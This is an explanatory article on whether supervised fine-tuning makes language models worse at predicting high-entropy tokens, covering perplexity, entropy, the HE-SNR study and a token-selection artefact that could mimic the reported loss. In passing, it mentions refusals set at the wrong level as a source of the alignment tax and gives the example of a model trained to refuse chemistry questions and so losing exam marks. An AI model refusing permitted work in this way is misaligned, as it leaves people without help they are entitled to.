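# Does supervised fine-tuning make language models worse at predicting uncertain tokens, and does that explain the alignment tax?

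## What are uncertain tokens, and what is the alignment tax?

A large language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A later stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains it on example responses so that it answers questions or carries out tasks instead of merely continuing a document. Training a model to behave as its developers want can also make it lose some of its earlier ability, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Its causes are not settled. After studying coding agents, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *HE-SNR*: SFT improved the models' predictions on average but worsened them where the models were least certain what came next.

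### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position, the model uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

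A base model has learned only this prediction task, and it can make a poor assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments, which is a reasonable guess at what would follow such a line on a web page.

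Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on the same task as pretraining, predicting the next token, but on different text. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to users' requests, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to predict those responses token by token.

In both stages the training pushes down the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss. Call the token that actually comes next in the text the target token. The loss at that position is

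loss = −ln p(target)

where p(target) is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The standard SFT objective adds up these losses over every token of the example response. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, count it as a limitation that the objective treats all tokens uniformly, whatever the model already predicted at each one.

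Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and global perplexity is the perplexity over all scored tokens. Lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had split its probability evenly among four tokens each time, including the target.

Even in ordinary SFT, a model's behaviour can improve while its perplexity gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over their examples. The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass, but further passes kept raising the scores that human raters gave to the model's answers.

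### Entropy

Perplexity needs a target. Entropy does not: it measures how widely the model spreads its probability, before anyone looks at what came next. The formula is

H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over all the candidate tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An even split over two tokens gives 0.69 nats, over three 1.10, and over four 1.39. In general an even split over k tokens gives ln k, and Wang, Fu and colleagues include the short proof that no other distribution over k tokens can exceed it. A lopsided split scores lower. With 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, entropy is 0.33.

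An entropy of 1.10 nats can mean that there are three likely candidates for the next token, or that there is one clear favourite and many unlikely alternatives. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.8 to one token and 0.01 to each of twenty others has an entropy of 1.10 nats.

An uncertain token is a position where a model's entropy is above a stated threshold, which the researcher chooses. Because entropy depends on the model, a position that is uncertain for a base model may not be uncertain for the same model after SFT.

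Uncertain tokens are a minority. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined over a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only 20% were above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument. Word endings, bits of source code and parts of formulas had the lowest. The high-entropy positions also seem to matter more for results, because making the model's choices less random there lowered its scores much more than doing so everywhere else.

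Not every uncertain token is a turning point. Wang, Fu and colleagues print examples where a coding model is evenly split between tokens. One split is between a single and a double quotation mark, which Python treats alike, and another is between "with", "when" and "if". *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) describes a similar mixture among the tokens to which models most often give low probability. Some are interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright", while others, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", accompany real doubt in the reasoning. Worse prediction at uncertain tokens could therefore mean worse reasoning, or only a shift between interchangeable tokens such as quotation marks.

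### Uncertain is not the same as surprising

A token is uncertain when the model spreads its probability across many possible tokens, and surprising when the model gave the target token a low probability. In the table, low probability means one in ten or less. Entropy measures uncertainty, and loss measures surprise. If the next token were drawn from the model's distribution, the average loss would equal the entropy, but the two can differ greatly at a single position.

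| Combination | Example | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, unsurprising | A closing bracket has probability 0.99, and the text has the bracket | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Certain, surprising | "Ball" has probability 0.99; the text has "truncated icosahedron", whose first token had 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.61 |
| Uncertain, unsurprising | "With", "when" and "if" have a third each, and the text has "if" | 1.10 | 1.10 |
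| Uncertain, surprising | All ten digits have 0.1 each, and the next digit of a line number is 6 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The probabilities in the first two rows are invented for illustration, while the last two rows are real predictions by the coding model. A high loss doesn't necessarily mean the model is doing badly. In the digit example, the line number in an error message is close to arbitrary, so spreading probability evenly across the digits is about the best prediction available.

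The ball example comes from Diao and colleagues, who use the term "confident conflict" for cases where a model is certain of its prediction but gives the token in the training data a low probability. The model's prediction in their example isn't wrong, since a football is both things. In other cases the model is mistaken. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) searches for such cases by giving a base model multiple-choice questions from the SFT data and flagging those where it puts more than a set probability on an answer other than the labelled one. Low entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that a prediction is true, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about token probabilities generally.

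A researcher who selects tokens by high loss will include the icosahedron, but selecting by high entropy will miss it, even though its loss is twice that of the digit.

### How an average can hide a loss

Since most tokens are easy, the average loss can fall while predictions at the hard ones get worse. Suppose that SFT lowers the loss on 95% of tokens from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises it on the remaining 5% from 1.6 to 1.9. The averages are

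before: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.175

after: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.1425

and taking exponentials, global perplexity falls from 1.19 to 1.15. On the easy tokens the target's typical probability has gone from about 0.90 to 0.95. On the hard ones it has dropped from 0.20 to 0.15, and perplexity over those tokens alone has risen from 5.0 to 6.7.

With the same gain on the easy tokens, the loss on the hard 5% could rise much further, to 2.55 (a target probability of about 0.08), before global perplexity returned to its starting value. These numbers are made up and show only that the pattern is possible. Measurements are needed to determine whether it happens in real models and whether it harms their performance.

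### Where the alignment tax comes from

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than the question about uncertain tokens. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a general worry that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. They defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. To look for the tax, they began each task with a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

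The results, reported under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", were mixed. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

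Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for losses in performance caused by training. After SFT, they trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that get high scores from a second model trained on human comparisons. GPT-3 then answered users' requests better, but its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining into RLHF reduced these drops but didn't eliminate all of them. The drops concerned them partly because developers may reject an alignment method with a high tax and use an unaligned model that scores better.

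Neither of these early accounts isolates the effect of SFT. One concerned a prompt, and the other reported losses in models trained with both SFT and RLHF.

### What the phrase means now

The commonest sense is still a drop in test scores, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

tax = Φ(model before alignment) − Φ(model after alignment)

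Here Φ is the score on some set of general tests. A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a gain.

The measured tax depends heavily on which tests go into Φ. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on worked mathematics problems. Its average on three general tests fell from 76.6 to 70.6, a tax of 6.0 points. Its average on three mathematics tests rose from 34.5 to 40.1, which would be a tax of −5.6 under the same formula. The losses also varied widely among the general tests. GLM4-9B lost 12.9 points on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, but only 0.3 on CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-4B lost only 0.6 points on MMLU but 10.7 on CLUEWSC.

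In a second sense, the alignment tax is a loss of variety in a model's output. Liu (2026) uses the phrase this way in *The Alignment Tax*, where repeated attempts at a question all produce the same answer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists reduced variety among the known drawbacks of alignment, along with weaker reasoning scores and poorer calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right).

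Chen and Shen's use of the term is the furthest from the original. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), they train or prompt a model towards one value, such as security, and measure how far its judgments on other values shift with it. They count any unintended linked shift as tax, even if it is an improvement. Other papers include burdens on the developer. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) separates a performance tax from taxes on development and on time to deployment, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes implementation complexity in a "safety tax".

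The proposal about uncertain tokens concerns the first sense of "alignment tax", lost capability. Higher perplexity at those tokens is a tax in that sense only if the model also gets worse at something people want it to do.

### The tax and catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through later training of any kind. It overlaps heavily with the alignment tax, and some authors treat the two as the same thing. Diao and colleagues describe the tax as the form forgetting takes when developers fine-tune a language model. They include fine-tuning for mathematics or medicine, even though its aim is not to make the model better behaved.

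Forgetting and the alignment tax are different, though, because either can occur without the other. Training on medical text can damage a model's arithmetic, which is forgetting without alignment. Small models wrote worse code when given Askell and colleagues' prompt, but they hadn't forgotten anything, since their parameters were unchanged and their scores recovered once the prompt was removed. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse chemistry questions will lose marks on a chemistry exam even if it still knows the answers.

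Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which erases knowledge from the model, from the alignment tax, which constrains behaviour and leaves the knowledge in place but suppressed. The evidence usually can't support so clear a distinction, because a lower test score looks the same in either case. Sun and colleagues more cautiously attribute a substantial part of the tax to a kind of forgetting, in which safety updates disturb parameters that general abilities depend on. They also name other possible contributors: the choice of data, a badly specified objective, refusals set at the wrong level, optimiser settings, and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

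## What did the study that reported the effect measure?

The finding about SFT comes from *HE-SNR*, a paper that Wang, Fu and colleagues released in January 2026 and presented that year at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their main goal was to predict how good a coding agent a base model would become after fine-tuning, and they built a measure from the model's uncertain tokens to do this. Near the end of the paper, they also applied the measure to models before and after SFT, and it was worse after SFT.

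### Forecasting a coding agent's score

They wanted to predict a model's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues, such as bug reports, in Python projects like Django and scikit-learn. The model gets the issue and the project's whole codebase. It works as an agent, searching files, running commands and editing code over many turns. Hidden tests then check whether its final patch works.

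A base model hasn't been trained to call tools in the format the benchmark requires, so developers fine-tune it before testing it. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and SFT, in which the model trains on dense material such as code and mathematics and learns to handle longer texts. To check whether mid-training is going well, they take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through), fine-tune it and run the benchmark. This is expensive, and chance variation in the fine-tuning can obscure differences between checkpoints.

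Wang, Fu and colleagues concluded that global perplexity, a shortcut anyone can compute on a base model, mostly measures a model's ability to replicate a text exactly. On text written by agents, the model's most likely token was the target more than 90% of the time, and perplexity moved almost in step with that percentage.

The other problem appeared when the developers extended the models' context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 32,000 tokens to 128,000. They did this by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, which temporarily blurs the model's attention. Two hundred steps into the extension, the larger of the two models had worse perplexity than before, and its most likely token matched the target less often. But the target was among its ten most likely tokens about as often as before, and the checkpoint scored higher on SWE-bench after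 fine-tuning. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this temporary damage the "Long-Context Tax", which is unrelated to the alignment tax.

Both models come from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token, while LongCat-Flash has 560 billion and uses about 26 billion. All five authors disclose that they work or intern at Meituan.

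### The text they scored

The researchers ran each model over existing text, without having it generate any, and recorded the probability it assigned to each target token.

The text consisted of 500 trajectories, complete records of an agent working on a task. All came from successful attempts at tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Each trajectory was at most 32,000 tokens long, so that every checkpoint could process it whole. The trajectories totaled about 12.5 million tokens, an average of about 25,000 each.

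A trajectory alternates between observations, thoughts and actions. In an example from the paper, the observation is Django source code that defines a class, `ExtendsNode`, with no parent class. In the thought, the agent notes that the class lacks a method because it doesn't inherit from `Node`. In the action, the agent tells an editing tool to replace `class ExtendsNode():` with `class ExtendsNode(Node):` in that file.

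The model gets all of this as context, but Wang, Fu and colleagues scored only the actions. They left out observations because the computer, not the agent, produces them, and thoughts because filler words such as "Now" and "Let" are common there. They also filtered the actions, using pattern-matching to remove the tags around each command and any markdown formatting, a code parser to remove comments, and a last pass to remove extra whitespace, line breaks, isolated symbols and decoration. In the Django example, this leaves roughly the name of the editing command, the file path and the two versions of the line of code.

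A model can predict nearly all of that correctly by copying, because the path and the old line already appear in the context and the new line repeats the old one except for a single word. That word fixes the bug but has little weight in the average, which is a fair reason to look at a subset of tokens.

The recorded action is only one way of solving the problem. Another agent might have run a different search first, or named a variable differently, and passed the same tests. Wang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they treat the recorded token as a reference and not as an absolute standard. But both of their measures depend on the probability of that token, so a model that shifts probability towards an equally good alternative gets a worse score.

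### Entropy among the ten likeliest tokens

To find uncertain tokens, they used a shortened form of entropy. At each position they kept the ten likeliest tokens, rescaled those ten probabilities to add up to 1, and computed

H₁₀ = −Σ q ln q

where q is a rescaled probability. The highest possible value is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Computing it costs less than using the whole vocabulary and leaves out the long tail of very unlikely tokens. Little is lost in coverage, as the ten likeliest tokens included the target at over 99.6% of positions in their test text.

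Counting only the ten most likely tokens can greatly change the entropy at a single position. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and twenty others 0.01 each, entropy drops from 1.10 nats to 0.55 because eleven of the unlikely tokens no longer count. A high top-10 entropy is therefore better evidence than a high full entropy that the model has several serious candidates.

### The peaks at ln 2 and ln 3

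Next they plotted the distribution of top-10 entropy for three groups of filtered action tokens. When the target was the model's most likely token, entropy was mostly close to zero. When it was not, entropies clustered around ln 2 (0.69) and ln 3 (1.10). When the target was outside the top two, the weaker checkpoints had a broad hump around ln 4 (1.39), while the stronger ones had a distinct peak at ln 3.

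An even split over k tokens has an entropy of ln k, so they interpret the peaks as positions where the model has narrowed its options to two or three tokens and splits its probability evenly between them. They call this an "entropy-compressed state", or "reasonable hesitation", and build their Entropy Compression Hypothesis on it. An untrained model spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, which for 100,000 tokens means an entropy of about 11.5 nats. According to this hypothesis, training progressively shrinks the set of candidates, and an intelligent model keeps a small, well-chosen set where several continuations are reasonable. They offer this as a refinement of an older idea that intelligence is compression, meaning a low average loss.

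One of the study's examples of a three-way split comes from a test script. The agent has just computed two plans and is starting a new line of code. LongCat-Flash gives a probability of 0.3332 each to "print", "expected" and "assert". With these, the agent could display the result, write down what it should be, or check it immediately. The recorded token is "assert". The three tokens are different ways to proceed, although all of them could lead to the same test.

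Other examples matter less. In one, the agent searches for files named `settings.py` and limits the number of results. The model gives "1" and "5" equal probability as the first digit of the limit, and the agent wrote 10. Five of the ten examples from action tokens are choices between digits, which fits poorly with Wang, Fu and colleagues' suggestion elsewhere in the paper that the ln 2 peak represents general reasoning and the ln 3 peak rigorous logic.

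The peaks also result partly from how the positions are grouped. One group contains the positions where the target is outside the model's top two tokens. If the model is evenly divided between two tokens and the target is one of them, the position can't be in this group, so the smallest even split that regularly appears in it is three-way. The grouping therefore favours a peak at ln 3 over one at ln 2. It doesn't explain the more interesting observation that the peak moved from ln 4 to ln 3 during training.

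Entropy also changes little near its maximum. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.673 nats, compared with 0.693 (ln 2) for a 50/50 split. If all two-way splits were equally common, a fifth of them would have entropies within about 0.02 nats of ln 2, a band that covers only 3% of the range. Some clustering at ln 2 would therefore appear even if models had no tendency towards even splits. The clustering is weaker with three tokens.

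Rounding may explain why so many of the printed probabilities are exactly equal. Models often compute in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight significant bits. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding noise in text generation, explains that the raw scores behind the probabilities can then only be multiples of 0.125 when they are between 16 and 32. In its data, the top two tokens were exactly tied at 1.5% of positions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a similar cluster of ties and switches to a more precise format to analyze the gaps between top tokens. If Meituan's models ran in bfloat16, some of the perfect ties could be slight preferences that rounding erased. This would barely affect entropy, since removing a gap of 0.125 between two tokens changes the split from 53/47 to 50/50 and raises the entropy by about 0.002 nats.

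Similar clusters appear in other models. Wang, Fu and colleagues found peaks at ln 2 and ln 3 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and in DeepSeek-V3, using the same trajectories, and again in all four models on 5,000 mathematics questions. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined three smaller models on general instructions, code and mathematics in *LP-SFT*, a follow-up with the same lead author. They found clusters at even splits over one to five tokens and over ten. The ten-way splits were mostly digits in strings such as dates, web addresses and random identifiers. The instruction-tuned versions of the models generally had more of the even splits over one to five tokens than the base versions did.

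These checks make it likely that the peaks are common in language models. The tests on Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 concern where entropies cluster and used only base models, so they provide no evidence about whether SFT makes those models' predictions worse. They can be mistaken for checks of the claim about SFT because *HE-SNR* describes them as evidence that its findings generalise.

### The threshold and the two measures

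The peaks determined where Wang, Fu and colleagues drew the line for an uncertain token. Stronger models already tended towards three-way splits, and SFT pushed them further in that direction. To forecast performance after SFT, they reasoned, one should look at the uncertainty that SFT doesn't clear up, which they expected to find at positions with four or more candidates. They put the threshold halfway between the two entropies:

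ε = (ln 3 + ln 4) / 2 ≈ 1.24 nats

That is the entropy of an even split over about three and a half tokens. The High-Entropy Decision Set consists of the scored positions where top-10 entropy is above this threshold and the target is among the ten likeliest tokens. They added the second condition to exclude tokens to which the model gives very low probability, because they thought such mismatches were often matters of style and would distort the average.

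None of the paper's fifteen examples belongs to the set of tokens that the claim about SFT concerns. The examples of two-way and three-way splits, including "print", "expected" and "assert", all have entropies below the threshold of 1.24. The only examples above it are ten-way splits between digits, and those come from observations, which Wang, Fu and colleagues didn't score. They describe the tokens in the set as critical points of reasoning, but they give no example from the set, so readers can't check that description against one.

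On this set they computed two measures. HE-PPL is ordinary perplexity restricted to the set:

HE-PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(target) )

where n is the number of positions in the set. Lower is better. HE-SNR, short for High-Entropy Signal-to-Noise Ratio, divides the target's probability by the entropy at each position and averages the results:

HE-SNR = (1/n) Σ p(target) / H₁₀

HE-SNR divides the probability of the target token (the signal) by the entropy (the noise), so a higher value is better. The paper introduced this division in response to the Long-Context Tax. When the context window grew, the number of uncertain tokens rose sharply and HE-PPL got worse, while HE-SNR kept rising along with SWE-bench scores.

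Three invented positions illustrate how the measures work:

| Position | p(target) | Top-10 entropy | Loss | p(target) / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens have 0.2 each, and the target is one of them | 0.200 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.124 |
| The target has 0.6, and nine others share the rest equally | 0.600 | 1.55 | 0.51 | 0.387 |
| Another token has 0.6, and the target is one of nine sharing the rest equally | 0.044 | 1.55 | 3.11 | 0.029 |

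The average loss is 1.74, so HE-PPL is 5.7. HE-SNR is the average of the last column, 0.18.

If the target's probability in the third row falls to 0.01, and the eight other unlikely tokens take up the difference, HE-PPL rises by nearly two thirds, to 9.4, but HE-SNR falls by only 4%, to about 0.17. Because HE-PPL uses logarithms, a few targets with very low probabilities can dominate it, whereas HE-SNR depends mainly on the positions where the target has a relatively high probability. Both measures got worse after SFT, so a handful of extreme cases is a less likely explanation than it would be if only HE-PPL had worsened.

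Both measures also have a limited range, because no target in the set can have a probability above about 0.71. If a model gives any token a higher probability, its top-10 entropy is below the threshold however it divides the rest, so the position isn't in the set.

The paper's main result was that, across the two models' checkpoints, HE-SNR on the filtered actions tracked later SWE-bench scores more closely than global perplexity did.

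### Before and after SFT

To get those SWE-bench scores, Wang, Fu and colleagues had to fine-tune every checkpoint they wanted to test. They used more than 10,000 trajectories of software engineering work and trained for three passes over the data. This gave them fine-tuned models to set beside the base models, and they compared the two on three measures:

| Measure | Change after SFT | Meaning |
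|---|---|---|
| Global perplexity | Fell | Better prediction on average |
| HE-PPL | Rose | Worse prediction in the High-Entropy Decision Set |
| HE-SNR | Fell | Worse prediction in the High-Entropy Decision Set |

The evidence for this is one figure with a panel for each measure. Wang, Fu and colleagues give no table of the values, and their discussion reports the direction of the changes but not their size. They call the degradation significant but report no statistical test. Their account doesn't settle whether the rise in HE-PPL was closer to a small increase or a doubling, which would have quite different implications for lost capability.

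Their interpretation goes well beyond the three measures. They say SFT teaches the model stylistic patterns, and that to learn them the model "sacrifices prediction accuracy on critical high-entropy tokens", which impairs its reasoning in complex situations. They call this an intrinsic source of the alignment tax in software engineering.

HE-PPL and HE-SNR measure the probability that the model gave the target token, so "accuracy" is a misleading word here. In most of the machine learning literature, and earlier in the same paper, accuracy means how often the model's most likely token is the target. Suppose the target is the most likely token at some position both before and after SFT, but its probability falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The loss rises from 1.05 to 1.39, but accuracy in the usual sense doesn't change.

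In that ordinary sense, accuracy over all the scored tokens improved. Wang, Fu and colleagues report that SFT considerably increased the share of positions where the target ranked first, and moved other targets up into the top three. In LongCat-Flash, the checkpoint that the longer context window had temporarily damaged made far fewer correct top guesses than its predecessor before SFT, but about as many after SFT. The figure also shows that in the small, hard part of the text, the target typically had a lower probability after SFT than in the base model.

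Impaired reasoning is an inference from that result. The researchers did not look at which tokens lost probability, so they could not tell whether SFT had made the models worse at choosing a fix or had only changed their preferences between, say, a limit of five results and a limit of ten. They acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that SFT is sensitive to code style. For future work, they propose rewriting code into a standard form so that uncertain tokens reflect logic instead of stylistic differences.

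However, style can't easily explain the whole result. Wang, Fu and colleagues produced the 500 test trajectories by the same method as the SFT data so that the two would match. Fine-tuning should therefore have taught the models the habits of the text they were scored on, including the usual number of search results. This probably accounts for much of the improvement in global perplexity. It also makes it more surprising that the models got worse at predicting uncertain tokens, since a model that has learned an author's habits should also be better at predicting the author's arbitrary choices.

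Overtraining could also explain the effect, since the LongCat models went through three passes over the training data, and in Ouyang and colleagues' study GPT-3's held-out loss rose after just one. The LongCat models' global perplexity still improved, so they hadn't overfitted in the usual sense, but predictions of the hardest tokens might be the first to get worse with too many passes. Comparing the models before and after SFT can't separate the effect of SFT in general from that of the third pass. That would require scoring the models after each pass.

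The set of uncertain tokens depends on the entropies of whichever model the researchers are scoring. SFT lowers entropy at many positions, so the scores before and after SFT may not cover the same tokens.

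## Could the drop come from how the tokens are chosen?

The drop could come from how the tokens are chosen, because Wang, Fu and colleagues don't state whether they compared the base and fine-tuned models on the same tokens. They may have chosen the positions once, with the base model, and kept them for both models (a fixed set). Or they may have applied their definition separately to each model (a re-selected set), in which case they compared the models on different tokens. Their formula implies re-selection, but they may have used a fixed set for this one comparison without mentioning it.

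When HE-PPL got worse during LongCat-Flash's context extension, they attributed it to a jump in the number of high-entropy tokens, so they knew that the score depends partly on which tokens qualify. SFT should reduce that number, since it lowers entropy. But they report the number only for base checkpoints, so we don't know how many tokens the scores after SFT are based on.

### How the score can get worse while every token improves

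Take three uncertain tokens, A, B and C, with invented probabilities:

| Token | p(target) before SFT | Entropy before | p(target) after SFT | Still in a re-selected set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.80 | No |
| B | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.80 | No |
| C | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.12 | Yes, entropy still 1.5 |

A and B drop out because 0.80 is above the set's ceiling of about 0.71. The scores are then:

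| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT, fixed set | After SFT, re-selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE-PPL (lower is better) | 5.43 | 2.35 | 8.33 |
| HE-SNR (higher is better) | 0.133 | at least 0.59 | 0.080 |

On the fixed set, both measures improve because all three targets became more likely. On the re-selected set, only C remains, so HE-PPL is 1/0.12. Global perplexity would also improve. Re-selection alone can therefore produce the whole pattern in the study (better global perplexity, worse HE-PPL and worse HE-SNR) even if SFT has made no prediction worse.

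Smaller changes can also produce the effect. Suppose a set has 100 tokens, half with a target probability of 0.25 and half with 0.10, giving an HE-PPL of 6.3. If SFT makes the model confident and correct on 25 of the easier tokens and leaves the other 75 unchanged, the re-selected set loses those 25 and its HE-PPL rises about 17%, to 7.4. It's hard to judge whether a shift like this would be enough to explain the reported drop without knowing the drop's size.

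Medical statisticians call a close relative of this effect the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985) described how new diagnostic techniques moved some lung cancer patients from a good stage to a worse one. These patients were sicker than those who remained in the good stage and healthier than those already in the worse one, so survival rates rose in both stages even though individual patients' outcomes didn't change. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the new techniques couldn't alter, the earlier and later cohorts had similar survival rates. Similarly, using the same set of tokens before and after fine-tuning would keep changes in group membership from affecting the comparison.

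With tokens, the migration can make both groups look worse, because A and B were the easiest of the uncertain tokens and, at 0.80, may be among the hardest of the confident ones. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, an article on lung cancer surgery, points out that migration doesn't affect survival in the whole cohort, because nobody can migrate out of it. The equivalent for a language model is global perplexity, which improved after SFT. But global perplexity can improve even when a few hard tokens are really harmed, so this improvement doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

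### Which tokens probably left the set

Re-selecting the tokens can make the score better or worse, depending on which tokens drop out. If most of them are tokens the model learned to predict, the score on the remaining tokens will look worse. If SFT made the model confident of the wrong token at many hard positions, those positions would drop out too, and the score could look better.

There is some reason to expect the former. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compared the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its training data before and after SFT. The least likely tokens gained the most probability, while the most likely ones barely changed. Gains are usually smaller on text the model hasn't trained on, but the LongCat models' test trajectories closely resembled their SFT data, which should have helped the gains carry over.

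Re-selection would also explain why the models seemed to get worse on the very kind of text they were fine-tuned on. When the threshold is applied to a fine-tuned model, it selects the tokens that the model is still uncertain about after SFT. Tokens the model learned to predict would drop out of the set, leaving those that fine-tuning hadn't helped it predict.

It is unknown how much SFT changes which tokens count as uncertain. One way to measure this is to compare which positions are in the most uncertain 20% before and after training. Wang, Yu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B trained with reinforcement learning and found an overlap of 86.67% at the end of training. A fixed percentage keeps the size of the set constant, so only its membership can change, whereas a threshold in nats lets both change. SFT may cause more turnover than reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026)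 compared the two on competition mathematics and found that SFT altered the model's predictions at far more positions.

### Entering and leaving the top ten

SFT can also change whether a target meets the set's top-ten condition. Suppose that the target at a fourth position, D, is the base model's twelfth choice, with a probability of 0.01, so D isn't in the set. SFT then makes the target the sixth choice, with a probability of 0.03, and D enters. If A, B and C had stayed as they were before SFT, adding D would raise HE-PPL from 5.43 to 8.55, even though the model now gives D's target three times the probability. Conversely, when a target slips from ninth place to eleventh, its poor score no longer counts in the average.

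The ten likeliest tokens included the target at over 99.6% of positions, but most positions are easy, so the condition could still discard a sizeable share of the uncertain ones. If one token in fifty were uncertain and every miss fell among those, it would discard about a fifth of them. *Sparse but Critical* gives some reason to think that SFT changes which tokens are in the top ten. It found that where a fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the base model's, SFT promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three more often than reinforcement learning did.

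### A real loss that re-selection would hide

Re-selection can also make SFT look better than it is. Suppose that an agent could equally well begin its next command with `grep`, `find`, `ls` or `cat`, and that in the test trajectories each appears a quarter of the time. The base model gives each a probability of 0.25. Its perplexity at such positions is 4, the best that any model could achieve. After SFT it gives `grep` 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The expected loss becomes

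0.25 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.75 × (−ln 0.1) = 1.82

and the expected perplexity rises from 4 to 6.15. The model has become a worse predictor of what these agents do. Its entropy has meanwhile fallen from 1.39 to 0.94 nats, so the position leaves a re-selected set and the damage disappears from the score.

The effect on HE-PPL then depends on the rest of the set. If half the set were positions like this one, and the other half stayed at a target probability of one third, HE-PPL would start at 3.46. It would rise to 4.30 on a fixed set but fall to 3.00 on a re-selected set, an apparent improvement. A re-selected score can therefore overstate or understate the harm.

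### Calibration and accuracy

Top-1 accuracy counts only whether the likeliest token is the target, so it stays at 25% in the `grep` example despite the damage. Before SFT, the four commands are tied, and whichever one the model ranks first is right a quarter of the time. After SFT, the model ranks `grep` first, which is also right a quarter of the time.

The base model was calibrated, since it gave each command a probability of 0.25 and each appeared 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model is overconfident, since it gives `grep` 0.7 but `grep` still appears only 25% of the time. Log-loss penalises this heavily because the other three commands now have low probabilities, and one of them appears three times out of four.

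Accuracy can improve while log-loss gets worse. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, gives its top choice a probability of 0.6, and is right 60% of the time. If training makes it right 70% of the time but raises its confidence to 0.95, perplexity rises from 1.96 to 2.55. So HE-PPL can rise, even on a fixed set of tokens, when the model picks the right token more often.

Overconfidence after fine-tuning is well documented, mostly on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Putting the questions in the models' chat format added another 2.74% to the calibration error. Released instruction-tuned models have often had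 preference training as well as SFT, so SFT may not be the only cause. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on MMLU whichever instruction dataset the developers had used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats worse calibration as the normal result of post-training, since developers optimise for accuracy and rarely measure calibration.

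*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives reason for caution about that generalisation. It tested 12 ways of scoring a model's confidence across six models and three datasets, a total of 216 combinations. Between the first and last pass of SFT, calibration got worse in 110 of them, just over half, and only two of those changes were statistically significant. The effect of SFT on calibration seems to depend a good deal on the task, the number of passes and how researchers extract a confidence score.

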